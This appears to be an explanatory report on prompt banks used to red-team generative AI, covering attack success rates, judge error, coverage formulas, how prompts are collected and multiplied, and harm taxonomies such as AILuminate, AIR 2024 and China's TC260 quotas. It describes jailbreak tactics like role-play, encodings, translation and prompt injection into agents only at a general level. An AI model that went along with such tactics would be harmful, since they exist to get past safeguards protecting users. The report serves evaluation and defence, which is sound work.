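# Large prompt banks for testing generative AI: how coverage is claimed and how it can be checked

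## What a prompt bank is and what a coverage claim says

A prompt bank is a stored collection of labeled test inputs used to check whether a generative AI system misbehaves. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, image generators and coding assistants, produce new material in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Companies run prompt banks before they release a model and again after they change it. Academic groups publish them as benchmarks so that anyone can run the same tests on different models, and security firms sell them as part of a product. Testing with a prompt bank is a form of red teaming, which means attacking a system, in its owner's interest, to find its weaknesses.

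Some banks hold a few hundred prompts and others hundreds of thousands. A large bank is not necessarily varied, since a hundred thousand prompts could all be requests for help with the same fraud. Publishers therefore also state how many kinds of harm, industries and methods of attack their banks cover. What they counted determines whether buyers, regulators and developers can stop looking for problems in those areas, as they are tempted to do.

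### One test, from prompt to rate

A test starts with a request that the system should refuse or handle with care. The tester sends it plainly or wraps it in an attack tactic, a way of getting past the system's refusals, such as asking the model to play a character. The prompt goes to the system under test, which is the model or product together with its settings and safeguards. The settings are included because the same model may refuse under one set of standing instructions and comply under another. Finally, a judge (a person, a keyword rule or another AI model) classifies the response as a failure or not.

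The attack success rate adds these verdicts up:

attack success rate = (attempts that the judge counts as failures) / (all attempts)

For example, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, by Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli of the data company Scale AI (November 2026), reports results on 1,849 prompts about misusing cybersecurity skills. The leading open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, produced a violation on 44% of the prompts, or roughly 810. Every closed model from the leading laboratories stayed under 16%, and the best two stayed under 1%.

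The result of the formula depends on what counts as an attempt. Most systems choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and compliance the next. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed a published comparison of two attack methods, which scored 89% and 31%. The higher-scoring method had drawn 392 responses to each request and put forward the most promising one, while the other had drawn a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to an older Llama model with no attack tactic, at a setting that made its responses very random. They counted a request as successful if any of 50 responses complied, and the success rate was 83%.

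Judges make mistakes too, and the mistakes need not cancel out. If a judge catches a share TPR of the real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of the acceptable responses, the rate it reports will on average be

reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both actually fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. On one system the judge's errors are mostly missed failures, so the reported failure rate is 46%. On the other they are mostly false alarms, so the reported rate is 60%. The gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

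### Three kinds of label

A prompt might ask the system to write, as a character in a story, a message that would trick a bank's customers into revealing their passwords. Its hazard category, the kind of harm sought, is fraud. Its attack tactic is role-play, and its domain, the industry or field of use, is banking. A tester could change any one of these without changing the other two, for example by hiding the request in an encoding instead of using role-play, or by moving the deception to a hospital's billing office.

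Prompt banks differ in the labels they use. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sorts its prompts by hazard. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, sorted attacks by the attacker's goal and technique, with no column for industry. Publishers can most easily neglect the domain label, which matters a good deal for a specialized product. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, give the example of a banking chatbot, whose attack success rate can mislead if the prompts have nothing to do with banking or finance. They suggest reporting separate rates for prompts inside and outside the product's field.

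Combining different kinds of labels also inflates numbers. A publisher with 40 hazard categories, 25 attack tactics and 10 domains can add them to advertise 75 categories, or multiply them to advertise 10,000 scenarios, without writing any more prompts. Each of the 10,000 is a cell, a combination such as fraud, role-play and banking, and any given cell may contain no prompts.

### Coverage as a fraction

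Software testers settled on a definition long before chatbots. In the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, as AKIT's *test coverage (1)* entry gives it, coverage is the percentage of specified items that a set of tests has exercised. The important word is "specified", because somebody has to write down the items first. For a prompt bank the items are cells, and the definition becomes

C(k) = (cells with at least k valid prompts) / (cells on the target list)

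where k is the minimum number of prompts that a cell must hold before it counts. The table shows an invented bank of 1,074 valid prompts, sorted by four hazards and three tactics.

| Hazard category | Role-play | Encoding | Multi-turn persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraud | 420 | 160 | 12 |
| Hate speech | 310 | 95 | 4 |
| Self-harm | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Privacy violation | 25 | 6 | 1 |

Eleven of the twelve cells hold at least one prompt, so C(1) is 92%. Seven hold at least ten, so C(10) is 58%, and three hold at least a hundred, so C(100) is 25%. The publisher could add ten thousand more role-play prompts about fraud without changing any of these percentages.

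Using more than one prompt per cell makes a weakness less likely to go unnoticed. If a system fails on one in five prompts of some kind, a single prompt will miss the weakness 80% of the time, but ten independent prompts will all miss it only about 11% of the time. Ten near-duplicates would meet the minimum but add little, because they test almost the same thing.

C(k) treats every cell as equally important, which few people would defend. The weighted form gives each cell a weight:

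weighted C(k) = (total weight of cells with at least k valid prompts) / (total weight of all cells on the list)

If each self-harm cell in the invented bank counts five times as much as any other cell, weighted C(10) is 46%, because two of the three self-harm cells fall short. If each fraud cell gets the fivefold weight instead, weighted C(10) is 79%.

So the weights need a justification. The two obvious ones are how often a harm comes up and how bad it is, and they can conflict. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, cite estimates from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, in which sexual content is more than a hundred times as common as self-harm. If weights were based on frequency alone, self-harm would barely affect the figure. Weights based on severity would presumably make self-harm count for more than sexual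 content, but few benchmarks provide a basis for them. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

Iyer and colleagues faced both choices when they audited three widely used public benchmarks against a grid of four attacker aims by six techniques. They counted attack methods, where the formula above counts prompts. Together the benchmarks reached 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Two of those six held only a few methods that were not the benchmark's focus; without them, coverage was 4 of 24, or 17%. When Iyer and colleagues instead weighted each cell by its number of known attack types, coverage rose to about 80%. They prefer the unweighted figure. That seems right for this purpose, because the weights are based on what researchers have studied most, so a neglected threat counts for little.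 None of the benchmarks tested attacks that aim to disrupt a service or run up its costs, and the 80% figure makes that gap easy to miss.

### The four parts of a claim

A complete claim for the invented bank would be: "Of the twelve cells formed by our four hazards and three tactics, seven hold at least ten separately written prompts, and two reviewers confirmed that each prompt asks for the harm on its label." It includes a list, a counting unit, a minimum per cell and a check that the prompts are valid. Publishers often leave out one or more of these, and each omission allows them to report a higher number.

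A coverage percentage needs a stated list of what the bank is meant to cover, because the list supplies the denominator. A publisher who draws up the list from the bank's own contents will always reach 100%. Even with an honest list, the percentage depends on which items are counted. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* gives an example from ordinary software, in which four tests are run on a program with four on/off settings. The tests exercise 19 of the 24 possible pairs of setting values, or 79%, but only four of the 16 complete configurations, or 25%. A stated list also lets readers see what lies outside it, and Yu and colleagues found that only 34% of the benchmarks they reviewed specify the risks they leave out.

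The size of a prompt bank depends on what is counted. A hundred independently written requests, called seeds, become two thousand prompts if a program rewords or translates each one in twenty ways. Counts of attack tactics can also be inflated when the same tactic has several names. Iyer and colleagues found one well-known attack under 29 names across 376 papers, so anyone compiling tactics by name could have counted it 29 times.

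In C(k), k is the minimum number of prompts per cell. A claim that omits k usually amounts to C(1), meaning that the publisher has at least one example of everything mentioned in the claim.

The validity check is the easiest part to overlook because an invalid prompt looks like any other row in the file. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set with ten prompts for each of 16 kinds of forbidden use. They judged that complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts about political activities, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. That category meets a minimum of ten prompts by the publisher's count, but has only one valid prompt if validity requires a clear violation.

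### "More than 200" strategies

On November 4, 2026, BotGauge (2026) announced a platform for red teaming AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks). According to the press release, the platform comes with "more than 200" attack strategies that cover tool misuse, policy bypass, multi-turn manipulation and prompt injection. This report cites the claim only as an example of wording, because a press release is not a technical specification and its omissions are not evidence about how well the product works.

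The list's four areas classify attacks in different ways. Prompt injection (an instruction hidden in material the system reads) and multi-turn manipulation describe how an attack arrives. Tool misuse describes what goes wrong, and policy bypass could describe almost any successful attack. If an instruction planted in a document led an agent, over several turns, to use a tool against its rules, the attack would fit all four areas. The announcement names no hazard categories or industries, so the 200 cannot be a count of cells in the sense used above.

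The unit, a "strategy", has no definition, and other companies' use of the word doesn't make its meaning clear. In a red-teaming tool that Microsoft (2025) introduced in April 2025, a strategy can be a single text encoding, and users can chain two encodings into a combined strategy. That November, Microsoft (2025) described the tool as having more than 20 strategies. BotGauge's count is ten times as large, but that doesn't mean its collection is ten times as broad. If 20 of Microsoft's strategies could all be chained in ordered pairs, counting each pair as a strategy would add 380 and bring the total to 400.

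BotGauge gives no minimum per area either. Its total could mean fifty strategies in each of the four areas, or one in each of three areas and all the rest in the fourth. BotGauge also doesn't say in the announcement whether anyone checked the strategies' validity, meaning that each one attacks what its name suggests. The evaluators it mentions, which are based on language models, do the judge's job of assessing the agent's behavior. They measure goal completion, accuracy and adherence to policy.

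### What no coverage figure can mean

No bank covers more than a tiny fraction of all possible prompts. A vocabulary of 1,000 words gives 10^30 strings of ten words, most of them nonsense, and a bank of a million prompts would hold one in every 10^24. Real prompts can also run to many pages and include images or files. Coverage therefore only makes sense against a finite list, which can only contain what the people who wrote it thought of. Yu and colleagues classed 81% of the benchmarks in their review as testing only known risks that the makers had defined in advance.

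Coverage also describes the test, not the system being tested. The 1,849 prompts that Oathout and colleagues used had the same coverage for every model, but the violation rate ranged from below 1% to 44%. A publisher could truthfully report full coverage of a list even if the system failed every test on it.

Some researchers do use "coverage" to describe results. In *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026), a paper on automated red teaming, it measures how widely an attack method finds failures in a target model across a set of policies, so a higher value can mean a better attack or a less safe model. A developer would want this value to be low for its own model, but C(k) to be high for the bank that tests it.

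## How the prompts are collected and multiplied

A cell may end up with hundreds of valid prompts or none, depending largely on how the publisher collected them. Publishers commission writers, recruit crowds, search logs of real conversations, run attack competitions, generate prompts with AI models, or pool older datasets. One bank may combine several of these methods, each of which fills some cells easily but leaves others with few prompts.

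| Source | Goes in | Filtered out | Comes out | Tends to be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned writers | A specification with quotas | Off-topic, unrealistic or repeated prompts | Even counts across the specified cells | Anything outside the specification |
| Crowds | Attempts by many workers or volunteers | Spam and repeats | Varied wording, mostly on familiar harms | Harms that take expertise to describe |
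| Logs of real use | Conversations with a live system | Personal data and harmless requests | Realistic prompts in realistic proportions | Rare harms, and uses that have not begun |
| Attack competitions | Entries against a few fixed targets | Invalid entries, sometimes failed ones too | Many tactics for a few goals | Harms and products with no task |
| Generation by models | Instructions and example prompts | Malformed, repeated or off-topic output | Large numbers in any cell the publisher names | Ideas far from the examples |
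| Pooling | Older datasets | Duplicates, if anyone looks for them | A wide but uneven range of topics | Whatever all the older sets left out |

### Commissioned prompts: AILuminate

Commissioning gives a publisher the most control, because a contract can set a quota for every cell. Version 1.0 of AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots, is a well-documented case. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes two sets of 12,000 English prompts: a practice set for developers and an official set for grading. Each set has 1,000 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. Five concern physical harm: indiscriminate weapons, violent crimes, suicide and self-harm, sex-related crimes, and child sexual exploitation. Five concern nonphysical harm: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property. The other two, sexual content and specialized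 advice (on elections, finance, health or law), count as hazards only in some contexts.

Every category includes prompts from two personas, or types of user. The naive persona asks for hazardous material outright. The knowledgeable persona knows roughly how safety measures work and gives a misleading context, such as a claim to be an AI-safety researcher. The suppliers had to spread their prompts evenly over hazards and personas, so each of the 24 combinations should hold about 500 prompts per set. With those combinations as the target list, C(k) would be 100% even for a minimum of several hundred prompts per combination.

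Equal quotas also give every category the same weight in the overall failure rate, so defamation counts for as much as child sexual exploitation. The published quotas don't set the mix of prompts within each of the 12 categories. Nonviolent crimes, for example, range from labor trafficking to hacking, but a supplier could meet the quota with prompts that were mostly about fraud.

MLCommons found its suppliers through direct contacts and an open call. The call, *AI Safety Prompt Generation Expression of Interest* (2024), was for about 50,000 prompts in each of English, French, Simplified Chinese and Hindi. About 80% were to be simple requests from malicious or vulnerable users, and 20% "generic adversarial" prompts. Ghosh and colleagues instead give a specification with an even split between personas.

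MLCommons invited six of more than 25 candidates to submit full proposals and sit for an interview. Six of its members scored these candidates on organizational strength, proposal, previous work, method and cost, and a seventh managed the process without scoring. After a second interview, MLCommons chose three main suppliers, which provided roughly equal numbers of prompts. Using three companies gives some protection against the habits of any one of them, but not against gaps in the specification they all worked from.

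Each prompt had to be novel, but a supplier could derive variants from a novel seed as long as they were not "essentially the same prompt". The supplier also had to hand over its templates with an explanation. The 24,000 prompts may therefore come from considerably fewer independently written requests.

MLCommons then evaluated the prompts for semantic diversity, realism, external validity and hazard coverage. To check realism, 15 volunteers each looked at 30 to 50 prompts across the four languages, for a total of 450 to 750 checks. Ghosh and colleagues report that all suppliers generally passed. The checks could probably have exposed a supplier whose work was poor throughout, but they were too few to assess each category reliably. Spread evenly over 12 hazards and four languages, 750 checks would give only about 16 for each hazard in each language. If a tenth of the prompts in one such group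 were unrealistic, there would be a nearly one-in-five chance that 16 checks found none of them.

According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, the suppliers generated more than twice as many prompts as the test required. MLCommons drew the practice and official sets at random from the same pool. It publishes a tenth of the practice set, or 1,200 prompts, and provides the rest on request. It keeps the official set hidden, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test. MLCommons also holds reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a system does much better on the old prompts than on the new ones, its developer has probably fitted it to the test.

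The random draw makes the two sets comparable, but it also gives them the same gaps. Variants of a single seed could end up in both sets, in which case a developer who trained a model on the practice set would be training it on close variants of official prompts. MLCommons could prevent this by assigning all of a seed's variants to the same set.

Ghosh and colleagues describe the bank's limits. Each test is one prompt and one response, so the tests miss harms that develop over a conversation. Neither persona is an expert attacker who adapts to a particular model, and the team expects such an attacker to get unsafe responses at a substantially higher rate. The team also worked in American English, in line with US cultural norms, and held no public comment period.

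Later releases have not removed the main limits. MLCommons (2025) added French in version 1.1 in February 2025, but in June 2026 it still listed the safety benchmark as v1.0 and single-turn. Its separate benchmark for jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals) covers the same hazard categories but adds attack tactics. That benchmark was still a v0.5 draft in June, although MLCommons had planned a v1.0 for the first quarter of 2026.

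MLCommons is making a bigger change to how it manages the prompts. In April, MLCommons (2026) described a system that will retire prompts that no longer distinguish between models, recalculate the balance across the 12 categories, and order new prompts to fill any gaps. Each prompt will have a record of who wrote it, when, by what method and why MLCommons included it. If the record also names the seed, an auditor could finally count seeds. MLCommons was building the first parts of the system during 2026.

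### Crowds, logs and competitions

In the April plan, MLCommons also widens the group of writers to include its staff, volunteers at member organizations, authenticated members of the public and hired specialists, because the v1.0 contracts concentrated expertise in a few organizations. It expects a broader group to bring more variety in style, vocabulary and cultural framing. That seems likely, because people in one country know scams and slurs that a contractor in another might not think of. But contributors who choose their own topics will mostly choose harms they have heard of, and few know enough to write a realistic request about a subject like money laundering. They therefore need quotas as much as contractors do, and their prompts need more quality control. MLCommons plans to put every contributor through a documented qualification process.

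With logs of real conversations, a publisher does not have to guess how people phrase things. But the logs contain each harm only as often as users raise it. At the ratio estimated for the WildChat conversations, a log with 100,000 sexual requests would have fewer than 1,000 about self-harm. To take equal numbers of each, a publisher would have to discard most of the log. A product that has not launched has no log to search.

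Privacy is the other obstacle. Ghosh and colleagues considered it almost impossible to use real users' prompts without their knowledge, given privacy requirements and the nature of the prompts. WildChat got around this by offering free access to a chatbot to people who agreed to have their conversations collected. But people who know that others may read their messages could hold back the requests that a safety test needs.

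Public attack competitions give entrants a reason to keep trying after the first refusal, so they are a good source of tactics that no specification anticipated. But the organizers choose the goals, and entrants focus on what earns points. In LLMail-Inject, for example, entrants attacked a simulated email assistant, so even a very large number of entries covers only one kind of product. Keeping only the successful entries adds another bias, because success depends on the particular target's weaknesses.

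### Prompts written by models

AI models can generate prompts for any cell that a publisher names, which is attractive when a bank needs many prompts. The data company Toloka, which supplied prompts for AILuminate, describes its method in *Standardizing AI safety with MLCommons*. It had six weeks to deliver 12,000 English prompts with French translations. Toloka and a team of experts first wrote 200 "golden" prompts. Toloka divided the 12 hazards into 375 subcategories and combined these with personas, scenarios and ways of framing the request. Models then generated prompts using golden prompts as examples, and experts accepted, improved or rejected the results.

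A model asked for a thousand examples tends to repeat the same few ideas, and the grid of combinations addresses this. Even so, the prompts are spread thinly, with an average of 32 per subcategory to cover all personas, scenarios and techniques. If each golden prompt belongs to one subcategory, at least 175 of the 375 subcategories had no golden prompt.

Toloka's account is hard to reconcile with MLCommons's description of the v1.0 prompts as "human-authored". Ghosh and colleagues required suppliers to record whether a language model had generated or translated any part of a prompt, which implies that MLCommons allowed it. Perhaps "human-authored" is meant to include model-generated prompts that experts reviewed. The difference matters for coverage because a reviewer can reject a bad prompt but will not notice a good one that the model never proposed. MLCommons could settle the question by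 publishing the share of prompts that models generated.

Models can also tailor prompts to a target. Ghosh and colleagues describe a preliminary study in which the company PRISM Eval used an automated tool to improve attack prompts, raising their effectiveness from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. Techniques that succeeded against one AI system were often less effective against others, so a bank of attacks tuned to one system could make a different system look safer than it is. The same caution applies to banks of winning competition entries.

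### Pooling older datasets

Combining existing datasets takes little work, and the pool can cover more topics than any one of its sources. In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) began with the categories of ten older safety datasets. They split vague categories, such as illegal activities, into specific ones and had the language model GPT-4 sort the old prompts into the new list. Four of the authors reviewed the prompts that did not fit and revised the list, repeating this until all four agreed that it needed no more changes. The final list had 44 topics, some of which, such as legal advice and political campaigning, had appeared in only a few earlier studies.

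The old prompts covered the topics on this list very unevenly. Fraud, sexual content, social stereotypes and system intrusion were overrepresented, and prompts about fraud were more than three times as common as prompts about self-harm. After Xie and colleagues removed duplicates and poor prompts, many topics had too few left for a balanced set, so they wrote new ones until every topic had ten, for a total of 440. Only 26 of the 440 are identical to prompts in the older datasets, so the old prompts contributed more to the list of topics than to the final wording.

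Without this kind of rebalancing, each dataset's share of a pool depends on its size. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing framework from the Chinese company Tencent that draws on sixteen datasets with about 7,248 prompts in total. Two datasets hold 5,330 of the prompts, or 74%, while the dataset on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons holds 116. If a model failed on half of those 116 and on nothing else, its failure rate over the whole pool would be 0.8%. A reader would need the framework's separate breakdown of results by harm and attack to notice those failures.

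Different pools can also draw on the same earlier datasets. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, is one of the sixteen datasets in the Tencent framework and one of the ten used to build SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench also draws on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, which are among the five benchmarks that *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) combines into a single evaluation. PyRIT, an open-source testing tool from Microsoft, can load all 1,200 of AILuminate's public prompts as seeds.

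Such overlap is unsurprising when testers rely on so few datasets. Kaiyom and colleagues cite a review that counted 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 and found that developers had used only 12 of them on leading models as of March 2024. A company that runs three pooled banks and finds no failures may think it has three independent results, even though some of the same prompts were in all three banks.

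Yang and colleagues describe a common loader for their sixteen datasets but no step that merges duplicates. Even thorough deduplication would not remove patterns of phrasing inherited from the source datasets. Every AdvBench prompt is an imperative, as Xie and colleagues point out, and models can respond differently when the same request is phrased as a question. A pool that relies heavily on AdvBench will contain few questions unless another source supplies them. Recording each prompt's original dataset would at least let users see how much two pools have in common.

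### Multiplying the seeds

Once a publisher has a set of seeds from any source, a program can multiply them:

attempts = seeds × wordings × languages × tactics × settings

A publisher that combines 200 seeds with five wordings, four languages and ten tactics has 40,000 prompts. Sending each prompt under three settings of the system under test makes 120,000 attempts, but they still cover only the original 200 requests.

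SORRY-Bench uses a simple version of this design. Its 440 seeds are all plain imperatives. Xie and colleagues transformed each one in 20 ways, using writing styles such as slang, misspellings and questions, as well as persuasion techniques, encodings, and translations into languages such as Tamil and French. This produced 8,800 variants in addition to the seeds.

The variants are useful because the request stays the same while its form changes. If a model refuses most of the seeds but complies with their translations, the language is the likely cause. Xie and colleagues tested more than 50 models and found that the form of a request often affected their responses. The models were inconsistent in languages with little training data, in uncommon dialects and when a request included technical terms.

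Variants add much less to the coverage of harms. Seeds and variants together form a grid of 44 topics by 21 forms, or 924 cells, with ten prompts in each, so C(10) is 100%. But the same ten self-harm requests appear in all 21 forms, so if none of the ten concerned disordered eating, none of the 210 self-harm prompts would either.

Templates can inflate a count with even less effort. AILuminate's predecessor, v0.5, had more than 43,000 prompts, according to AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024). MLCommons made them by combining sentence fragments that described a hazard with templates such as "I want to know how to". If every fragment were combined with every template, 430 fragments and 100 templates would produce 43,000 prompts. Version 1.0 has only 24,000 prompts, but given its novelty rule, they are probably more varied.

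Translating prompts fills a real gap, because a model that refuses a request in English may comply in Hindi, and only a Hindi prompt can reveal that. But translation can't add a harm that the prompt's English-speaking author did not know about. AILuminate's main suppliers could use machine translation with human revision, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this method and of the suppliers' lay understanding of Indian culture. MLCommons therefore commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an organization based in India, to create 1,000 Hindi prompts on hate and another 1,000 on sex-related crimes. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers, and used data from its own tool against online abuse. The other ten hazard categories did not get prompts made this way.

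Extra models and repeated runs increase the number of attempts without adding any tests to the bank. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, reports 48,540 conversations with ten models. Its suite has 809 metrics drawn from 26 benchmarks, so each model had six conversations per metric. The conversation count measures how much testing was done, and an eleventh model would raise it by 4,854 without adding any metrics.

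Publishers can avoid most of this confusion by stating the number of seeds and each multiplier separately. SORRY-Bench, for example, has 440 seeds and 20 transformations. The Tencent framework has at least 26 attack operators, which are programs that apply a tactic to a prompt. A tester who applied 26 of them to each of the 7,248 pooled prompts would get 188,448 attack prompts. A buyer who saw only that total could not tell that the prompts came from at most 7,248 separate requests.

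## Lists of harms as the measure of coverage

A buyer who knows how many separate requests a bank contains still needs to know which harms those requests leave out. That requires a list of the harms the bank should test. Because this list is the denominator of C(k), a publisher can change a coverage figure a great deal by choosing a different list, without changing any prompts.

### Where the entries come from

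People who write these lists usually start from laws and company policies, records of past incidents, expert judgment or earlier lists. Incident records show that a harm can happen, but they omit anything nobody has reported. Merging earlier lists is quicker. *LITMUS* (2026), a paper on choosing which risks to document for a particular use of AI, describes the MIT AI Risk Repository as a catalog in which experts consolidated existing classifications.

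A working group chose AILuminate's 12 hazard categories by consensus. According to Ghosh and colleagues, anyone could join, but most members were researchers and engineers. The group wanted a list simple enough for wide adoption and meant it as a minimum that some developers would exceed. Those aims favor a few broad categories, such as nonviolent crimes. A company can drop either or both of the two categories that are hazards only in some contexts. If its product is supposed to write sexual content, for example, its coverage is measured against 11 categories instead of 12.

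The AIR 2024 list is much longer, with 314 categories. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes how researchers built it from eight government documents (from the European Union, the United States and China) and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They read every line, extracted each risk and merged entries that differed only in wording. For instance, OpenAI and Google both restricted medical, legal and financial advice, so those became shared categories. Only Google's policy for its Gemma models mentioned accounting and government services, which became categories of their own. The researchers did this by hand to avoid errors a language model might introduce. They then grouped the 314 categories into 45 broader ones, those into 16, and those into four.

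Combining so many documents added harms to the list that individual sources had missed. The list has 11 kinds of harassment, and no company's policy listed more than six of them. The US executive order on AI of October 2023 warned against uses that disempower workers, and none of the company policies mentioned such uses.

But some additions are harms that many developers would not want to test for. Chinese rules prohibit content that subverts state power, and the researchers describe the enforcement of such rules as censorship. A developer outside China could reasonably leave those entries out, so covering 100% of the full list would be the wrong target. The sources also change. OpenAI's 2024 policy dropped categories on depicting violence and on warfare that were in its 2023 policy, so the same method applied a year later could produce a different list to measure coverage against.

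### Twelve categories or 314

The longer list is long partly because the researchers combined each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, which gave 60 categories, and each privacy violation with each type of sensitive data, which gave 72. These categories make up 42% of the 314. At the 45-category level, privacy and discrimination account for only four categories, or 9%. An unweighted coverage figure therefore gives these two subjects more than four times as much influence at the finest level as at the 45-category level, although nobody decided that they were four times as important.

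The choice of list can affect measured coverage more than anything in the bank does. Suppose a publisher has 1,200 prompts, 100 for each AILuminate hazard, split evenly between two topics its writers chose. Suppose also that each of the 24 topics matches one of AIR 2024's 314 categories, and that the topics fall into 15 of its 45 broader categories.

| List | Categories on the list | Categories with at least ten prompts | C(10) |
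|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AILuminate | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| AIR 2024, broader level | 45 | 15 | 33% |
| AIR 2024, finest level | 314 | 24 | 8% |

All three percentages are correct. The publisher could raise the lowest one by spreading its prompts over more topics, but if each prompt counts toward only one category, 1,200 prompts can provide ten each for at most 120 categories, or 38% of the longest list. Providing ten prompts for every category would take at least 3,140 prompts for that list and 120 for the AILuminate list.

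Real benchmarks show the same effect. *AIR-Bench 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared three benchmarks with the 45 broader categories. HarmBench, which has seven categories of its own, covered 12 of the 45. HEx-PHI, which has 11, covered 23. SALAD-Bench, a pool of eight public datasets, covered the most, with 32 (71%). The comparison set no minimum number of prompts per category, so these figures are closest to C(1), and a stricter minimum could lower them but not raise them.

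All three benchmarks missed automated decision-making, nonconsensual nudity and attempts to discourage people from voting, among other categories. A developer who ran only these older benchmarks would have missed at least one common weakness. Zeng and colleagues wrote prompts for all 314 categories and tried them on 22 models. When a prompt asked for a decision on someone's eligibility for credit, most models gave one without cautioning against using it in real life. Automated decision-making was among the three broader categories in which models refused least often.

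Finer categories also show differences that a single refusal rate for hate speech or self-harm would hide. In the same tests, models mostly refused to write hate speech about people's age, but many complied when the target was gender, occupation or genetic information. They refused requests about cutting less often than requests about suicide or eating disorders.

The drawback is that each category gets few independent prompts. Zeng and colleagues aimed for five to ten base prompts per category, then had a model write variants of them, some in an uncommon dialect and others with an appeal to authority. If every base prompt got both kinds of variant, AIR-Bench's 5,694 prompts come from 1,898 base prompts, or about six per category. If every category also has at least five base prompts, C(10) is 100% counting all prompts, but at most 21% counting only base prompts, because no more than 65 categories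 could have ten.

AILuminate has the opposite problem. Its rate for nonviolent crimes is based on plenty of prompts, but a reader cannot tell from the rate whether the failures concern fraud or drugs. A publisher could get most of the benefit of both designs by giving each prompt a broad label and a fine one, and reporting coverage at both levels. This would take little work while the prompts are being written, since the writer knows what each one is about.

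### Lists and quotas set by governments

Before an official list of harms can serve as the denominator for coverage, someone has to turn its legal language into things a prompt can test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four broad systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It has no formal table linking these risks to specific model capabilities, so *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) made its own links before sorting existing benchmark questions by risk. It assigned 88.2% of the questions to harmful manipulation, mainly because so many concern bias and false statements, and 0.4% to loss of control. It found no questions about a model's ability to do AI research.

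Those percentages appear to be shares of the questions, not C(k). Adding a benchmark with thousands of questions on bias would lower the share for loss of control without removing any test of it. The results also depend on which benchmarks and risks are included. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses a list of ten risks specific to agents and rates benchmark coverage of "autonomy and control" as moderate to high. Both findings can be true because agent benchmarks test behavior that question-and-answer benchmarks rarely test.

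China has gone further by setting quotas for the prompts themselves. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued a document numbered TC260-003. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks, ranging from inciting the overthrow of the socialist system to age discrimination, trade-secret leaks and unreliable medical information. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must build a test question bank that covers all 31. The recommended sizes are:

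- at least 2,000 questions in total
- at least 50 on each of the 17 risks that concern "socialist core values" or discrimination
- at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks
- an update at least once a month.

Covering every risk was mandatory, but the numbers of questions were recommendations, and missing a recommendation did not affect the overall assessment result. In principle, a company could have met the mandatory requirement with a single question on some risks.

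The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) followed as a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, and took effect on November 1, 2025. It keeps the same four figures, now in an appendix labeled "for reference", and adds that the bank should cover every language the service supports and every kind of output, such as text, images, audio and video. According to an introductory note to the English translation, it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given how fast Chinese companies release models.

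The minimums for individual risks add up to 17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130 questions, so a company can assign the other 870 to any risks, or even all to one. If a company meets the quotas and labels its questions correctly, C(20) on the official list is 100% and C(50) is at least 55%. This guarantee is stronger than most publishers offer. It ensures that every listed risk is tested, and an inspector can check the counts in minutes.

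The guarantee covers only what is in the bank, and a model can pass while failing badly on some risks. An assessor draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the responses must be free of all 31 risks. In a bank of 2,000 questions, nine of the risks with the lower quota could have 20 questions each, or 180 in total. A model that failed all 180, including every question on privacy and defamation, could still score 91% on the whole bank. Companies must also test whether the model refuses questions it should refuse, but the bank for that test has to cover only the 17 risks with the higher quota.

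Making the bank bigger can make the test worse. If a company expands its bank to 20,000 questions but includes only 20 on one risk, a random draw of 1,000 has more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of those 20. The assessor could avoid this by drawing a set number of questions for each risk and requiring a pass on each risk.

The quotas also count questions, not seeds. The updating rule sets how often the bank must change but not by how much. The 2025 standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then retest it. That is sensible during development, but if the same questions reappear in the formal assessment, a good score may only mean that the model has learned them.

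Four of the 31 entries are catch-alls, such as "other types of discriminatory content". They make the list look complete because almost any harm fits somewhere, but a company can fill them with whatever prompts are easiest to write. Biological weapons have no entry of their own, although TC260 told companies in 2024 to watch for AI that could help create them. One of AILuminate's 12 categories is for such weapons, so a bank could meet every Chinese quota and still have no prompts in that category.

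### The case against fixed lists

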